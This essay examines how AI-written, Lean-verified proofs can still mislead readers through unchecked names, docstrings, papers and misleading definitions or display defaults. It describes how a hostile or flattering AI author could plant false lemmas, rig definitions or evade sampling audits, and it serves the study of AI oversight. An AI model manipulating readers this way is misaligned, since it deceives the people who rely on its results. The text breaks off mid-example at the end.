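# Influence on human readers through the content of formally verified AI outputs

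## What a proof checker confirms and what a person reads

A proof assistant is a program in which people write theorems and proofs in a formal language strict enough for a machine to check every step. The most widely used is Lean, which Leonardo de Moura released as open-source software in 2013. Simons Foundation's *From Trust to Verification* describes how mathematicians, who cannot personally verify every result their work builds on, rely on authors they know and journals they trust. Lean appeals to them partly because a proof it accepts doesn't need that backing. The proof can come from a stranger, and AI systems increasingly write such proofs.

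The same property interests people who worry about AI systems they cannot trust. An oracle AI is an AI system restricted to answering questions, so it affects the world only through what people do with its answers. A capable system with aims of its own could still choose its answers for their effect on the reader, which is why some people propose accepting an answer only if it comes with a machine-checked proof.

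The alignment researcher Paul Christiano proposed an early, related scheme in *Cryptographic Boxes for Unfriendly AI* (2010). It would run an untrusted AI entirely under encryption, test its output automatically while the output was still encrypted, and decrypt only what passed. If a problem had one verifiably correct answer, people would see either that answer or nothing. Christiano noted that when a problem has several solutions, the AI can influence people by choosing which one to hand over.

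*Asking the Right Question* (Miranda, 2026) makes the case for Lean in particular. Most people could not audit the proof of Fermat's Last Theorem, but the theorem itself is one short sentence. If both are in Lean, the software checks the proof, and a person only has to confirm that the Lean statement is the theorem they meant. Miranda concedes that this is not trivial, and that a valid proof of the wrong statement is worse than no proof. Still, checking the statement is far less work than auditing the proof. Neither proposal settles what to do about everything else that arrives with the proof, which is usually the part people read.

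### How Lean handles a file

A Lean file is ordinary text, and it passes through five steps.

1. **Reading the source.** Lean splits the text into definitions and theorems. It treats comments as blank space. It keeps docstrings, the short descriptions that authors attach to a theorem for display in documentation, but stores them to one side.
2. **Translation.** From the line that announces the theorem, Lean builds the *formal statement*: the theorem in the system's core language, together with the definitions it uses. From the proof it builds a *proof term*, a formal object that records the whole derivation. Authors often write the proof as a script of short commands ("use induction", "simplify"). Lean runs the script at this step and passes on only the term that results.
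3. **The kernel check.** The *kernel* is the small part of Lean that decides whether a proof is accepted. In Lean's logic a statement is a type, and a proof of it is an object of that type. The kernel computes the type of the proof term and compares it with the formal statement.
4. **The verdict.** If the two agree, the verdict is "accepted", and later proofs may use the theorem. Otherwise Lean prints an error.
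5. **The axioms.** On request, Lean lists every axiom on which the finished proof rests. The list matters because an author can fill a gap with the placeholder `sorry`, which Lean lets through with a warning. Eigner, Süli and Hollós (2026), in *Trust, but verify, audit and attribute*, count a Lean result as a proof only if the list holds nothing beyond Lean's three standard axioms and no `sorry` occurs.

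The result of this procedure does not depend on how anyone found the proof term. Even a confused or hostile author cannot get a false statement accepted.

That last claim assumes a sound kernel, one that never accepts a proof of something false. In July 2026, Ramana Kumar published an AI-assisted "disproof" of the Collatz conjecture, a famous problem about whole numbers, and Lean's kernel accepted it because of a bug. Lean (2026) issued a corrected version on 28 July, and the forum user skybrian, in *Postmortem for Lean kernel soundness bug #14576*, quotes the developers as saying they pushed a fix one hour after the report. Work on *Lean4Lean* (2024), a checker for Lean written in Lean, had already turned up another such bug. From here on, we assume the checker is sound, since the difficulties that follow would remain even with a perfect kernel.

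### One theorem, written twice

Here is a theorem that says the order of addition does not matter, with neutral names:

```lean
theorem t1 (a b : Nat) : a + b = b + a :=
  Nat.add_comm a b
```

`Nat` is Lean's type of natural numbers, and `Nat.add_comm` is the library theorem that does the work. Now the same theorem from a less scrupulous author:

```lean
/-- Main safety result: a patient may receive the two drugs
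    in either order without added risk. -/
theorem dosing_order_is_safe (sedative painkiller : Nat) :
    sedative + painkiller = painkiller + sedative :=
  -- Several specialists have confirmed this. No further review needed.
  Nat.add_comm sedative painkiller
```

Lean accepts both. The comment about specialists disappears when Lean reads the source. The docstring about patients goes into the documentation and never reaches the kernel. The names of the variables make no difference either, because in the core language a variable is a position rather than a word. Both formal statements come out as

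∀ Nat, ∀ Nat, #1 + #0 = #0 + #1

where #0 stands for the number introduced last and #1 for the one before it. The proof terms coincide in the same way, and so do the lists of axioms. As for the theorem's own name, it works as an address by which later proofs can cite the result. The kernel therefore makes the same comparison twice, and accepts the second version for exactly the reason it accepted the first.

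None of this implies anything about drugs, and a reader who knows a little Lean will see that at once because the whole theorem fits on one line. Research results are harder to judge because their formal statements can rest on long chains of definitions, and readers rely on the names to follow them. If an author defines `SafeDose` so that every number satisfies it, the theorem that all doses are safe has a valid proof but doesn't establish that any dose is safe. The kernel uses the definition but not the meaning of the word "safe", so renaming `SafeDose` throughout would not change the result.

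### The layers of a delivered output

AI companies publish written explanations alongside formal proofs. In the summer of 2026 OpenAI published ten results in mathematics and computer science. *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science* explains that OpenAI staff helped to prepare the manuscripts and formalise the proofs in Lean, while the mathematical arguments were the AI's own. Willison (2026) also lists a PDF, written by the model, that "reconstructs how the proof came together" from reasoning traces that OpenAI did not publish. Readers therefore cannot check the model's account of its own discovery against those traces.

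From the inside out, a delivery of this sort has the following layers.

| Layer | Does the verdict depend on it? |
|---|---|
| Verdict and list of axioms | These are the results of the check |
| Proof term | Yes |
| Formal statement, with the content of its definitions | Yes |
| Proof script | Only through the proof term it produces |
| Names, comments, docstrings | No |
| Account of how the AI found the proof | No |
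| Paper | No |
| Repository page and press announcement | No |

The last four rows are *unchecked text*, which is everything that comes with a proof and could be changed without changing the verdict. (Renaming has to be consistent, or the file won't compile.) Even the checked layers leave the author some choice, because most theorems have many valid proofs and any of them will earn the same verdict. This is Christiano's point about multiple solutions again.

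On 6 October 2026, OpenAI posted 722 manuscripts by an internal model on 372 open problems. It withdrew three of them the next day. According to Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026), a sign error had invalidated the argument in one and a construction that the other two relied on. About 42% of the main results in the remaining 719 have Lean versions, and Eigner and colleagues quote the repository's warning that "some of the unformalized results could have issues". No kernel has confirmed the other 58% or so, so readers must rely on the prose for those results.

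The formalised results are more secure, but checking them is not finished. Four days after the release, Leech, Fraser and Grietzer (2026) wrote in *On mass-produced math* that no one had yet confirmed that the formal statements match the original problems. They did examine one of the most important statements, which comes from a 199-page paper in which the model proves that the Riemann zeta function, which governs the spacing of the prime numbers, has no zeros with real part above 7/8. The Lean statement takes nine lines and uses the definition of the zeta function from Lean's standard mathematical library, so Leech and colleagues see little room for rigging. Miranda's division of labour works well here, because a specialist can check the nine lines and nobody has to take the 199 pages on trust. People will still read the full paper for its ideas.

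OpenAI did not wait for such checks. 王 (2026) reports in *OpenAI一次性发布700篇数学论文* that an advisory group of mathematicians had told the company to publish before people had verified or even understood everything. Kevin Buzzard of Imperial College London agreed, arguing that people waste effort when they keep working on theorems that already have proofs. That seems a fair argument for speed, but publishing early also meant that many first readers met these results through the papers and the announcement. In *Sharing AI progress in mathematics*, OpenAI promises more Lean versions, and better exposition in future releases. Better exposition would help readers a great deal, but the proof checker's verdict does not cover it.

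### The argument in four premises

The worry about verified outputs can now be put precisely.

1. The verdict depends on only part of the output: the formal statement and the proof term.
2. The author of the output is free in the rest.
3. People read the rest.
4. Reading it changes what they believe and do.

An author can therefore influence people through an output that passes every check, and the checker's verdict does not limit that influence. The author need not be hostile. A model that habitually writes what its user hopes to hear would fill the unchecked text with flattering overstatement, and the checker would still accept its proofs.

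Premise 1 describes how the software works, and the two versions of the addition theorem illustrate premise 2. The disagreement is over the other two premises.

Miranda is in effect saying that premise 3 need not hold, because the reader can look at the statement, the definitions and the assumptions, and skip the prose. This is realistic for a famous conjecture with a short statement. It is less realistic for a new result, because the reader has to learn from somewhere why it matters. In the Simons Foundation's article, the mathematician Alex Kontorovich points out that journals consider whether a paper is interesting as well as whether it is correct, while Lean addresses only correctness. Lean will certify even a trivial fact, such as that 17 plus 18 equals 35. Its verdict therefore doesn't help a reader choose which of several hundred accepted theorems deserve a week's attention, and a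 reader who chooses by titles and abstracts is relying on unchecked text.

Premise 4 is hardly controversial in its weak form, since people write explanations to change what readers think. Commenters on Christiano's post took opposite extremes on how strong the effect can be. One suggested having the AI write a textbook that successive generations of researchers would rewrite, so that any manipulative pattern in the original would break. Another replied that a textbook able to hijack its reader could also make that reader write an equally destructive one for the next. Someone else doubted that printed text, read slowly as people normally read it, could rapidly and reliably "hack" anyone. Neither side had data. The argument requires only a much smaller effect, such as a confidently worded docstring making a tired reviewer skip a definition, and experiments on readers can test effects of that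 size.

The proposed remedies deny different premises. Eigner and colleagues deny premise 1 by extending the check to the prose. The claim is fixed in the author's words before any tool runs, and an auditor later translates the formal statement back into a plain sentence and compares it with the original claim. Eigner and colleagues accept that software cannot do this alone, since some claims are ambiguous and a person has to say which reading was meant. Premise 2 fails if the AI does not control what surrounds the proof, for instance because people write the explanation themselves or because the question has only one correct answer in one fixed format.

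Most of the technical proposals target premise 3. Stripping deletes the unchecked text before a person sees it. Answering only yes or no also withholds the proof. A zero-knowledge proof, a protocol that convinces a verifier that a statement is true and reveals nothing else, does the same without requiring anyone to trust an unverified answer. Anyone who wants to keep the explanations has to target premise 4, with warnings, training or better-prepared readers.

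The argument does not cover harm that comes from the checked part of the output, when a person reads a true formal statement, understands it correctly and learns something dangerous to know. Improving or deleting the docstrings would not prevent this.

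## When the written explanation says more than the checked proof

A Lean proof usually comes with a paper, and the two may not contain the same mathematics, though readers naturally assume they do. Eigner and colleagues distinguish the *claim*, which is what the author states in the paper, from the *artefact*, which is what the software runs (for Lean, the formal statement and its proof term), and the *verdict*, which is the checker's answer. There is one gap between the claim and the artefact, and another between the artefact and the verdict.

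A proof checker establishes that a proof is valid for its formal statement, but not that the formal statement matches the written claim. Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen (2026) give a simple example in *Navier-Stokes Lost in Translation*. An AI asked to translate "there are infinitely many odd numbers" into Lean mistakes "odd" for "prime" and proves that there are infinitely many primes. Lean correctly accepts the proof, but the proof is of a different theorem from the one requested.

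Eigner and colleagues define two degrees of fidelity between claim and artefact. An artefact is faithful to the *statement* if it has the same objects, the same quantifiers in the same order, the same hypotheses and the same conclusion down to every number, and every object the claim names exists. It is faithful to the *argument* if it also follows the author's route to the conclusion. Fidelity to the statement is enough for readers who only want to know whether a theorem is true, but those who want to learn from the written proof or reuse a step need both.

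### A wrong proof that becomes a correct one

Bastounis and colleagues use school algebra to show how the argument can go wrong while the statement stays the same. The theorem is that p(x) = x³ − x² − x + 1 is never negative when x ≥ −1. The written proof is that p has a double root at −1 and a single root at 1, so p(x) = (x − 1)(x + 1)², and that both factors are nonnegative for x ≥ −1.

The theorem is true, but the proof has two errors. It factors p(x) as (x − 1)(x + 1)², which expands to a different polynomial, x³ + x² − x − 1. The factor x − 1 is also negative for every x below 1. The correct factorisation is p(x) = (x − 1)²(x + 1), which is nonnegative on the stated range because the square can't be negative and x + 1 is nonnegative there.

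Bastounis and colleagues gave the wrong argument to OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra and asked it to write that argument as a Lean proof that compiles. The model found the right multiplicities and returned a correct proof. A Lean proof of this kind can be very short:

```lean
theorem p_nonneg (x : ℝ) (hx : -1 ≤ x) : 0 ≤ x^3 - x^2 - x + 1 := by
  have h : x^3 - x^2 - x + 1 = (x - 1)^2 * (x + 1) := by ring
  rw [h]
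  exact mul_nonneg (sq_nonneg _) (by linarith)
```

Lean accepts this, but the written proof is still wrong. A reader who receives both under the label "verified" may well believe that −1 is the double root.

A second experiment began with a correct proof that, if A is a symmetric matrix of real numbers, the diagonal entries of A² add up to at least zero. The written argument first diagonalised A, which means changing coordinates so that every entry off the diagonal is zero. The model's Lean proof skipped that step and used the fact that the sum equals the sum of the squares of all the entries of A. Both arguments are sound, but Lean's acceptance of the second is no evidence that the first is correct.

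The mismatch arises because the AI usually revises its translation of the written proof until Lean accepts it. If the theorem is true but the written proof is wrong, a faithful translation will never compile, so the process can finish only when the AI departs from the text, which it can do without any intent to mislead.

One could translate the accepted Lean proof back into English and publish that. Bastounis and colleagues object that somebody must then check the new translation, which is the same problem in reverse. They are right if the aim is a guarantee, but an explanation written from a correct proof still seems more likely to be accurate than one written before it.

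### OpenAI's Navier–Stokes paper

The Navier–Stokes equations describe how fluids move. Whether a smooth flow in three dimensions can break down was one of the Millennium Prize Problems, each of which carries a million-dollar prize from the Clay Mathematics Institute. OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026) announced on 8 September that it can, because a fluid that starts at rest, under a smooth outside force, can reach unbounded speed in finite time. An internal model found the argument in about 88 hours, and GPT-6 Astra then took another 17 hours to write and verify the Lean version. Quanta Magazine reported that the Lean check gave mathematicians confidence in the result.

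Bastounis and colleagues compared the paper with the Lean files and found two places where they part.

The first is equation (8.19), where the construction has to undo a derivative. Let F be a smooth periodic function of two variables with average zero, and let N be differentiation along the fixed direction (√2 − 1, 1). Then N⁻¹F is the function with average zero whose derivative in that direction is F. Write ‖G‖ₘ for the largest absolute value that G or any of its derivatives up to order m reaches. The two versions are:

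- paper: ‖N⁻¹F‖ₘ ≤ Cₘ ‖F‖ₘ₊₄
- Lean: ‖N⁻¹F‖ₘ ≤ Kₘ ‖F‖ₘ₊₅

Here Cₘ and Kₘ are constants that do not depend on F. The Lean bound is weaker because it requires control of five extra derivatives of F, while the paper's bound requires only four for the same conclusion.

The numbers of derivatives come from counting powers of |k|. F is a sum of waves, one for each pair k of whole numbers, and N⁻¹ divides each wave's coefficient by a number that can be as small as about 1/(1 + |k|). This can add one power of |k|, and taking m derivatives of the result adds m more. If F has m + 4 bounded derivatives, its coefficients shrink fast enough to leave terms of size (1 + |k|)⁻³. A sum over a two-dimensional grid converges whenever the exponent exceeds 2, so 3 is enough. The Lean proof uses an exponent of 4, which requires m + 5 derivatives.

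By this count the paper's sharper bound looks right, but readers have to do the count themselves because the kernel checked only the weaker bound. The difference doesn't affect the main theorem, since F is smooth and therefore has a fifth derivative.

The other mismatch goes deeper. Equation (10.19) belongs to a proof that two solutions of the same problem must coincide. Let w be the difference between their velocities. The proof considers w inside a large region of radius R and bounds the contribution of the pressure near the edge:

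- paper: (C/R) · [(B + 1)·B^(1/2) + R^(−3/4)·B^(3/4)]
- Lean: C · [(B^(1/2) + 1)·(A/R + 1/R²) + R^(−7/4)·B^(3/4)]

B measures the size of w in the region, and A measures how sharply w varies there. The last terms of the two bounds agree once 1/R is multiplied in, but the first terms differ and A appears only in the Lean version, so neither bound obviously implies the other. The Lean version is stronger in one respect, because it holds at every moment and the paper's holds only at almost every moment.

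The arguments also differ. The paper cites a known theorem about Riesz transforms, the operators that recover pressure from velocity. The Lean proof first uses a Sobolev inequality, which bounds a function by its derivatives, to reach a setting where the needed fact about Riesz transforms is easy to prove. This extra step introduces A. Perhaps the model added it because a Lean proof that rests only on the standard axioms needs a formal proof of every theorem it uses, not just a citation.

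GPT-6 Astra confirmed each mismatch in a little over three minutes, which suggests that the kind of model that wrote the Lean version can also find mistranslations in it. However, the test was not blind, because Bastounis and colleagues named the equation and told the model they suspected a mistranslation. They describe their own manual comparison as delicate and very time-consuming.

The main theorem is still proved. The mismatch concerns the written argument, and Bastounis and colleagues take no position on whether that argument is correct, as Hansen told Nathan Reed of El-Balad.com (2026): "We are not saying that the natural-language proof is wrong." Eigner and colleagues label such a case "proof changed", meaning that the claim holds, but by a different argument from the author's. The bound in (8.19), taken as a claim in its own right, would be labelled "statement changed".

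Reed writes that OpenAI presents the written proof and the checked proof as identical. The description of OpenAI's repository, *NavierStokesAndEuler*, is more modest. It refers to formalisations of "the results presented in" the paper and then lists the main theorems, which Lean did check. A reader could easily take "results" to include the lemmas, but that isn't the only reading, and the complaint applies more fairly to the readers' assumption than to the repository. Reed reports no response from OpenAI, and the company does not appear to have answered Reed's paper publicly since.

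Circelli told Reed that formalisation "is trying to replace peer review". A Lean check is better evidence that the main theorem is true than most peer review is, but it can't replace a referee for the paper, because nobody has run the paper through Lean. The written explanation and the checked proof are likely to differ more if the explanation comes later. Computational Complexity's *Navier-Stokes and Lean* (2026) observed the day after the announcement that researchers now use Lean as a time-stamp, to claim a theorem before writing it up in a form people can follow.

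A separate dispute concerns the theorem's significance. Howlett writes in *Did OpenAI solve the wrong Navier-Stokes problem?* that the proof seems to qualify for the prize only through a "controversial loophole". OpenAI proved statements C and D of the official problem description, so the dispute is about whether the official wording captures the question mathematicians had in mind, and Lean can't check that.

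For a reader who distrusts the AI, the lemmas matter more than the prize. A hostile author could prove a theorem in Lean and put a false lemma in the accompanying paper, at a step where the Lean proof takes a different route. The theorem would still be verified, but researchers who used the lemma would build on an error. OpenAI's paper shows no sign of this. Anyone who reads Lean can guard against it by taking the lemma from the Lean file, even if that version is weaker.

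### How far the impossibility result reaches

Bastounis and colleagues also prove that faithful translation is, in general, harder than the halting problem, which is the problem of determining whether a given computer program will eventually stop on a given input. Alan Turing showed in 1936 that no procedure can do this for every program and every input.

Bastounis and colleagues imagine a textbook whose author picks a polynomial p and defines n as the least natural number for which the equation p(n, x₁, …, xₖ) = 0 has no solution in natural numbers. The author then sets r = 1/(n + 1) and remarks that (r + 1)² = r² + 2r + 1. The algebra is trivial, but if the equation has a solution for every value of n, the textbook's n and r do not exist. Bastounis and colleagues hold that a faithful translator must then decline to translate.

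So the translator has to decide whether n exists. With nine or more unknowns, a polynomial equation can encode any computer program, so that it has a solution for a given n exactly when the program stops on input n. "The number n exists" then means "the program runs forever on at least one input". Deciding this for every program would be impossible even with a device that solved the halting problem. Adding further layers of "for every" and "there is" makes the task harder without limit.

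This limit applies to any single procedure that has to be right about every possible text, not to judgments about individual texts. If the polynomial is x₁ + x₂ − n, a person can see at once that x₁ = n, x₂ = 0 is always a solution, so n doesn't exist and the textbook is wrong. Similarly, programmers regularly prove that particular programs stop. The limit also doesn't apply to the nine-line Lean statement about the zeta function that Leech and colleagues read, because it is a particular text.

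The theorem also assumes a translator that must always either translate or declare translation impossible. It therefore does not apply to a system that may answer "undecided", as Eigner and colleagues allow their auditor to do. A translator could also write the doubtful assumption into the formal statement, as in "*if* n exists, then the identity holds". Readers who see the "if" know what remains to be shown, which is most of what one wants from a translation, although Bastounis and colleagues could object that the textbook contains no such "if".

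Eigner and colleagues conclude from the result that a human must stay involved. The mathematics alone doesn't support this, since people can't solve the halting problem either. A better reason is their point that only a person can settle what an ambiguous claim means. One of their test runs used the claim that the largest value of x·e^(−x), for x ≥ 0, is 0.37. The true maximum is 1/e, or 0.36788…, so the claim is false if 0.37 is exact and true if it is rounded. Lean refuted the exact reading and proved the rounded one.

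### When the display misleads

So far the paper has been the misleading part. A formal statement can mislead too, even when a person reads it carefully. Here is the faulty textbook in Lean, much as Bastounis and colleagues write it:

```lean
def B (n : Nat) : Prop := ∀ x₁ x₂ : Nat, (x₁ : Int) + x₂ - n ≠ 0
noncomputable def n₀ : Nat := sInf {n | B n}
noncomputable def r : Rat := 1 / (n₀ + 1)
theorem square : (r + 1)^2 = r^2 + 2*r + 1 := by ring
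```

`sInf` returns the smallest element of a set of natural numbers. No number satisfies `B`, so the set is empty and has no smallest element. But a Lean function must return a value for every input, and `sInf` returns 0 for the empty set. So n₀ is 0 and r is 1, and Lean accepts a theorem about a number that the textbook failed to define.

Ordinary symbols have defaults of this kind as well. Subtraction of natural numbers in Lean stops at zero, so 400 − 500 is 0. Consider this theorem:

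```lean
theorem within_limit (limit taken : Nat) : 0 ≤ limit - taken :=
  Nat.zero_le _
```

In ordinary arithmetic, 0 ≤ limit − taken means that the amount taken does not exceed the limit. In Lean, it is true of any two natural numbers, including a limit of 400 and an intake of 500, because natural-number subtraction gives 0 for 400 − 500. There is no comment to delete here, and neutral names would hardly help, because the minus sign itself is misleading. Lean also lets authors define their own notation, so a familiar symbol may mean something different in an unfamiliar file.

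The worry is older than AI-written proofs. Pollack (1997), in *How to Believe a Machine-Checked Proof*, asked how anyone could use a machine-checked proof of Fermat's Last Theorem as evidence for believing the theorem. He started from the view that belief requires some personal experience of understanding. But a person understands the formula on the screen, which a separate part of the software, the printer, produces from the internal formula.

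Wiedijk (2012), in *Pollack-inconsistency*, calls a proof assistant Pollack-consistent if it can correctly read back the formulas it prints. If it can't, a person may see one formula when the kernel has accepted another.

Lean stores a variable as a position, so the code that displays a statement has to assign the variable a name. The statement "for every number there is a different number" should appear as ∀ x, ∃ y, x ≠ y. If the display code names both variables x, the statement appears as ∀ x, ∃ x, x ≠ x, which means that some number differs from itself. The user then sees an absurd theorem marked as proved, even though the kernel checked the proof correctly.

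In a post to a mailing list for users of proof assistants, Kubota notes that Wiedijk examined HOL Light, Isabelle and other systems. Testing whether a system can correctly read back its own output is not enough, because a system that printed "true" as "false" and then read "false" back as "true" would pass. In *HOL Zero's Solutions for Pollack-Inconsistency*, Adams (2016) therefore also looks for faithfulness, which means that the text on the screen has to correspond to the formula inside the system.

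Kubota points out that Wiedijk and Adams both played the part of a malicious user. Someone who accepts files from an untrusted AI should likewise assume a malicious author. Kubota thought that full protection was probably possible only in the less interactive checkers, such as HOL Zero. Lean has a partial remedy in a setting that prints the details the display normally hides, but this makes the output much longer and tedious to read.

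### Reading the statement oneself

Reading the formal statement, as Miranda advises, avoids much of this trouble. It is better still for a person to write the statement before the AI starts and leave only the proof to the AI. The AI then cannot weaken the theorem, and any mistakes in the statement are the person's own.

Reading only the formal statement works well for a famous problem. Bastounis and colleagues worry that mistranslations will be hard to catch in Anthropic's Lean proof of Fermat's Last Theorem because it runs to 13 million lines. That length is a serious obstacle for anyone who wants to compare the argument with a paper, but not for someone who reads only the statement.

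It works less well when the statement rests on a chain of definitions. The theorem `square` mentions only r. To find the fault, a reader has to trace r to n₀ and n₀ to `sInf`, then read the documentation to learn what `sInf` does with an empty set. That chain is short, and in a new subject the AI may have written many of the definitions itself.

Eigner and colleagues propose a useful test for such cases, which is to change one ingredient and run the check again. If we replace `taken` with `taken + 1000` in `within_limit`, Lean still accepts the theorem, so the theorem never depended on the amount taken. The test exposes a statement that ignores one of its ingredients, but it won't reveal which of two sensible definitions the author had in mind.

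A formalisation can also be too long for readers to check. In the spring of 2026, Meta announced that it had translated 26 mathematics textbooks into Lean, with 45,000 declarations in about 500,000 lines. Other AI systems did most of the checking of whether the translations kept the original meaning. Bastounis and colleagues quote several Lean users who examined the translations themselves. Jack McCarthy found no accurate statements in a book for which Meta reported that 56% of the target statements were formalised. Brian Nugent found that the only successful formalisations in the algebraic geometry folder were of results already in Lean's standard library.

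A person who spent five minutes on each declaration would need 3,750 hours, or about two working years. The Lean users found errors quickly because errors were so common that almost any sample would contain some. If one declaration in a thousand had been wrong, a random sample of fifty would have missed the errors about 95% of the time, so an author who hid a single false definition would probably not be caught this way.

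Many readers don't know Lean. "Unless you know lean, you don't know what you have formalized," one reader commented under the Computational Complexity post. Another thought a wrongly coded statement was more likely than a bug in Lean, and presumed that someone had carefully checked the Navier–Stokes statement by then. OpenAI's repository points to instructions for Comparator, a tool that compares a proof with a fixed statement, but someone still has to read the fixed statement.

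## How presentation affects people who read proofs

Readers who can't follow a formal statement have to rely on other signs, such as who wrote the paper and how finished it looks. Mathematicians are a demanding test of whether these signs matter, because they are trained to judge the argument and ignore the author. Researchers were running experiments on mathematicians well before AI systems wrote proofs, and later studies of programmers added evidence about names and comments.

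### An expert's name

*The Effect of Authority on the Persuasiveness of Mathematical Arguments* (Inglis and Mejia-Ramos, 2009) reports three online experiments. The first had 384 participants, 190 of them research mathematicians and the rest undergraduates. Each participant read three arguments and rated how persuaded they were on a slider from 0 to 100. For each argument, about half the readers, chosen at random, also learned who had written it.

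The arguments differed in rigour. Fields Medal winner Timothy Gowers argued that the digits of π very probably contain a million sevens in a row, because they behave like random digits. J. E. Littlewood offered a picture as the only proof needed for a theorem about applying a function repeatedly. The remaining argument was a complete textbook proof, by induction, of a bound on the size of the nth prime. The second experiment, with 71 mathematicians, replaced the textbook proof with a harder one by George Pólya. The third, with 214, used the textbook proof again, and its readers were told to rely only on the information in the argument.

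The research mathematicians gave these average ratings, first without the author's name and then with it:

| Argument | Experiment 1 | Experiment 2 | Experiment 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gowers's heuristic | 35.8 → 45.9 | 27.8 → 40.0 | 24.2 → 35.8 |
| Littlewood's picture | 36.1 → 53.4 | 39.8 → 63.5 | 36.2 → 47.6 |
| Textbook proof | 82.2 → 80.3 | – | 90.4 → 83.9 |
| Pólya's proof | – | 78.7 → 78.7 | – |

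A famous name raised the scores of the informal arguments by 10 to 24 points. It did not raise the scores of the proofs, and the drop for the textbook proof in the third experiment could be due to chance. The undergraduates also ignored Littlewood's name, apparently because many had learned that a picture is never a proof and so had already made up their minds.

Inglis and Mejia-Ramos explain the pattern with a simple model, in which an author's name can affect readers' judgment only to the extent that they are still uncertain after reading the argument. The two proofs were short enough for a mathematician to check, so little uncertainty remained. Under this model, a name would matter for a proof that is too hard to follow, or that the reader has no time to follow. Inglis and Mejia-Ramos did not test this prediction, and they suspected that a sufficiently hard proof would be impractical to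 use in an experiment. Such proofs are now easy to find. For example, almost anyone who looks at the 199-page paper on the zeta function will still be uncertain about its proof afterward.

Surveys support the prediction, but they rely on mathematicians' self-reports. *How mathematicians obtain conviction*, by Weber, Inglis and Mejia-Ramos, reports that 72% of 118 research mathematicians agreed that it is not uncommon for them to believe a proof is correct because a journal published it. It also reports that 83% said a trusted author makes them very confident in a proof they read in a respected journal. Of 54 mathematicians asked about papers they were refereeing, where their job is to check the proof, 39% said a trusted author makes them very confident and 41% disagreed.

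One participant in the 2009 study said they trusted Gowers because a reputable mathematician would mention any evidence against the claim. That is reasonable to assume of a colleague with a reputation to lose, but people often ask an AI system for machine-checked proofs because they can't assume the system would mention such evidence.

### A short proof that divided its readers

In *On mathematicians' different standards when evaluating elementary proofs*, Inglis, Mejia-Ramos and colleagues (2013) gave 109 research mathematicians a short argument that the integral of 1/x is ln(x) + c. The argument swapped a limit with an integral, a step that is valid here but can fail in general, and did not justify the swap.

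Of the 109 mathematicians, 29 called the argument valid and 80 called it invalid. Half of the applied mathematicians accepted it, against 17% of the pure mathematicians. The researchers then showed everyone the objection about the swapped limit. More than 80% of each group thought the objection reasonable, yet 24 of the 29 who had accepted the proof still accepted it. They therefore disagreed with their colleagues about whether an author has to fill the gap, not about whether there was one.

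A proof assistant settles this sort of disagreement for the formal proof, because the kernel will not accept the swap until someone supplies the missing justification. But a paper published alongside the proof may still skip the step, and readers will still disagree about whether that matters.

In an earlier study described by Weber and colleagues, eight mathematicians each read six to eight arguments. They were unsure of an assertion 77 times. In 15 of these cases the reader proved it, but more often the reader sketched how a proof might go (33 cases) or tried an example or two (19 cases). These habits are efficient for reading honest work, where errors are mostly accidental. But an author who wanted readers to accept a false lemma could choose one that holds in the first few examples anyone would try.

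### Words and equations that add nothing

Extra text can persuade readers even when it adds no evidence. *On the persuasiveness of visual arguments in mathematics*, by Inglis and Mejía-Ramos, reports a study in which 56 research mathematicians and 58 undergraduates judged two pictures offered as evidence for Young's inequality, which compares the area of a rectangle with the areas under two curves. Of the 62 participants who also read a paragraph describing the pictures, 32 said the evidence showed the inequality to be definitely true, compared with 11 of the 52 who had only the pictures.

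Perhaps the paragraph simply told people where to look. To test that, a second experiment with 63 participants gave the pictures-only group arrows pointing to the important parts, and the paragraph still persuaded more people. I̶t̶ 

does state outright which area equals which integral, though, and the arrows leave the reader to work that out, so the paragraph may have done a little honest explaining as well.

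Equations can have a similar effect on people who don't work with them. In 2012 the mathematician Kimmo Eriksson asked 200 people with postgraduate degrees to rate the abstracts of two published papers. He gave one abstract an extra sentence containing an equation from an unrelated paper, which made no sense there. Among participants with degrees in the humanities or social sciences, 62% rated the abstract with the equation higher. Among those with degrees in mathematics, science or technology, 46% did, so the equation did not raise their ratings. Expertise seems to protect people in their own field, but nobody is an expert in most of the fields in which AI systems now produce results.

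How finished a document looks is another cue, and language models can make a document look finished with little effort. In *Theorist Toolbox*, Koren (2026) used Claude Opus 4.8 in three ways on one problem in economic theory, designing incentives for honest grading. He used a single careful pass, a pairing in which another company's model tried to refute each claim, and a team of agents with a reviewer that could reject their work. The single pass produced the cleanest document, ready to send to a referee, but it was the only one with no outside check. The pair of models had to withdraw or weaken three of its claims. The team's paper looked less polished because it listed what remained unproved.

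Koren presents this as a demonstration on three documents and claims no general correlation. Koren judged both the polish and the checking, and used no proof assistant. The comparison therefore shows that polish can be a bad guide to whether anyone has checked an argument, but it doesn't measure how many readers rely on polish.

### Names in program code

A Lean file is also a program, so studies of programmers bear on how people read it. In *Effects of Variable Names on Comprehension*, Avidan and Feitelson asked nine professional developers in 2017 to explain what six pieces of Java code from widely used libraries did, and timed how long each person took to reach a correct explanation. Some developers saw the original variable names, while others saw single letters first and the original names later.

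For three of the six pieces, the original names gave no significant advantage, which Avidan and Feitelson attribute to poor or even misleading names. A later review, *Considerations and Pitfalls in Controlled Experiments on Code Comprehension* (2021), goes further and describes the names as worse than consecutive letters of the alphabet. With nine participants, the experiment could easily have missed quite large effects, so the lack of a significant difference is weak evidence that there was none. The observation that some names misled people is more useful, because the libraries' programmers presumably meant to help, and someone who meant to mislead could choose more misleading names.

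In *Descriptive Compound Identifier Names Improve Source Code Comprehension*, 88 Java developers found an error in what a program did about 14% faster when the names were descriptive. The advantage disappeared when they were looking for a syntax error, which a person can find without understanding the code. Readers seem to use names to infer what the code means, so a name like `SafeDose` can also mislead them.

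Names may influence readers of a Lean file more than comments do, so deleting every comment but keeping the names may leave the larger influence in place. *How Developers Choose Names* (2021) cites field research in which experienced developers preferred to rely on variable names.

### Comments on a formal specification

*Programmers Are Poor and Overconfident Judges of LLM-Generated Assertions* (Kaufman and Murali, July 2026) reports the experiment closest to testing how people read a formal statement with its docstring. The participants were 86 Python programmers. Each saw ten functions, each with a *postcondition* (a formal statement of what must be true when the function finishes) written by a language model, and judged whether the postcondition described the function correctly.

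One function takes two lists and returns the elements they share, sorted and without repeats. Here is an incorrect postcondition for it, where `ret` is the returned list:

```python
assert ret == sorted([value for value in l1
    if value in l2 and ret.count(value) == 1])
```

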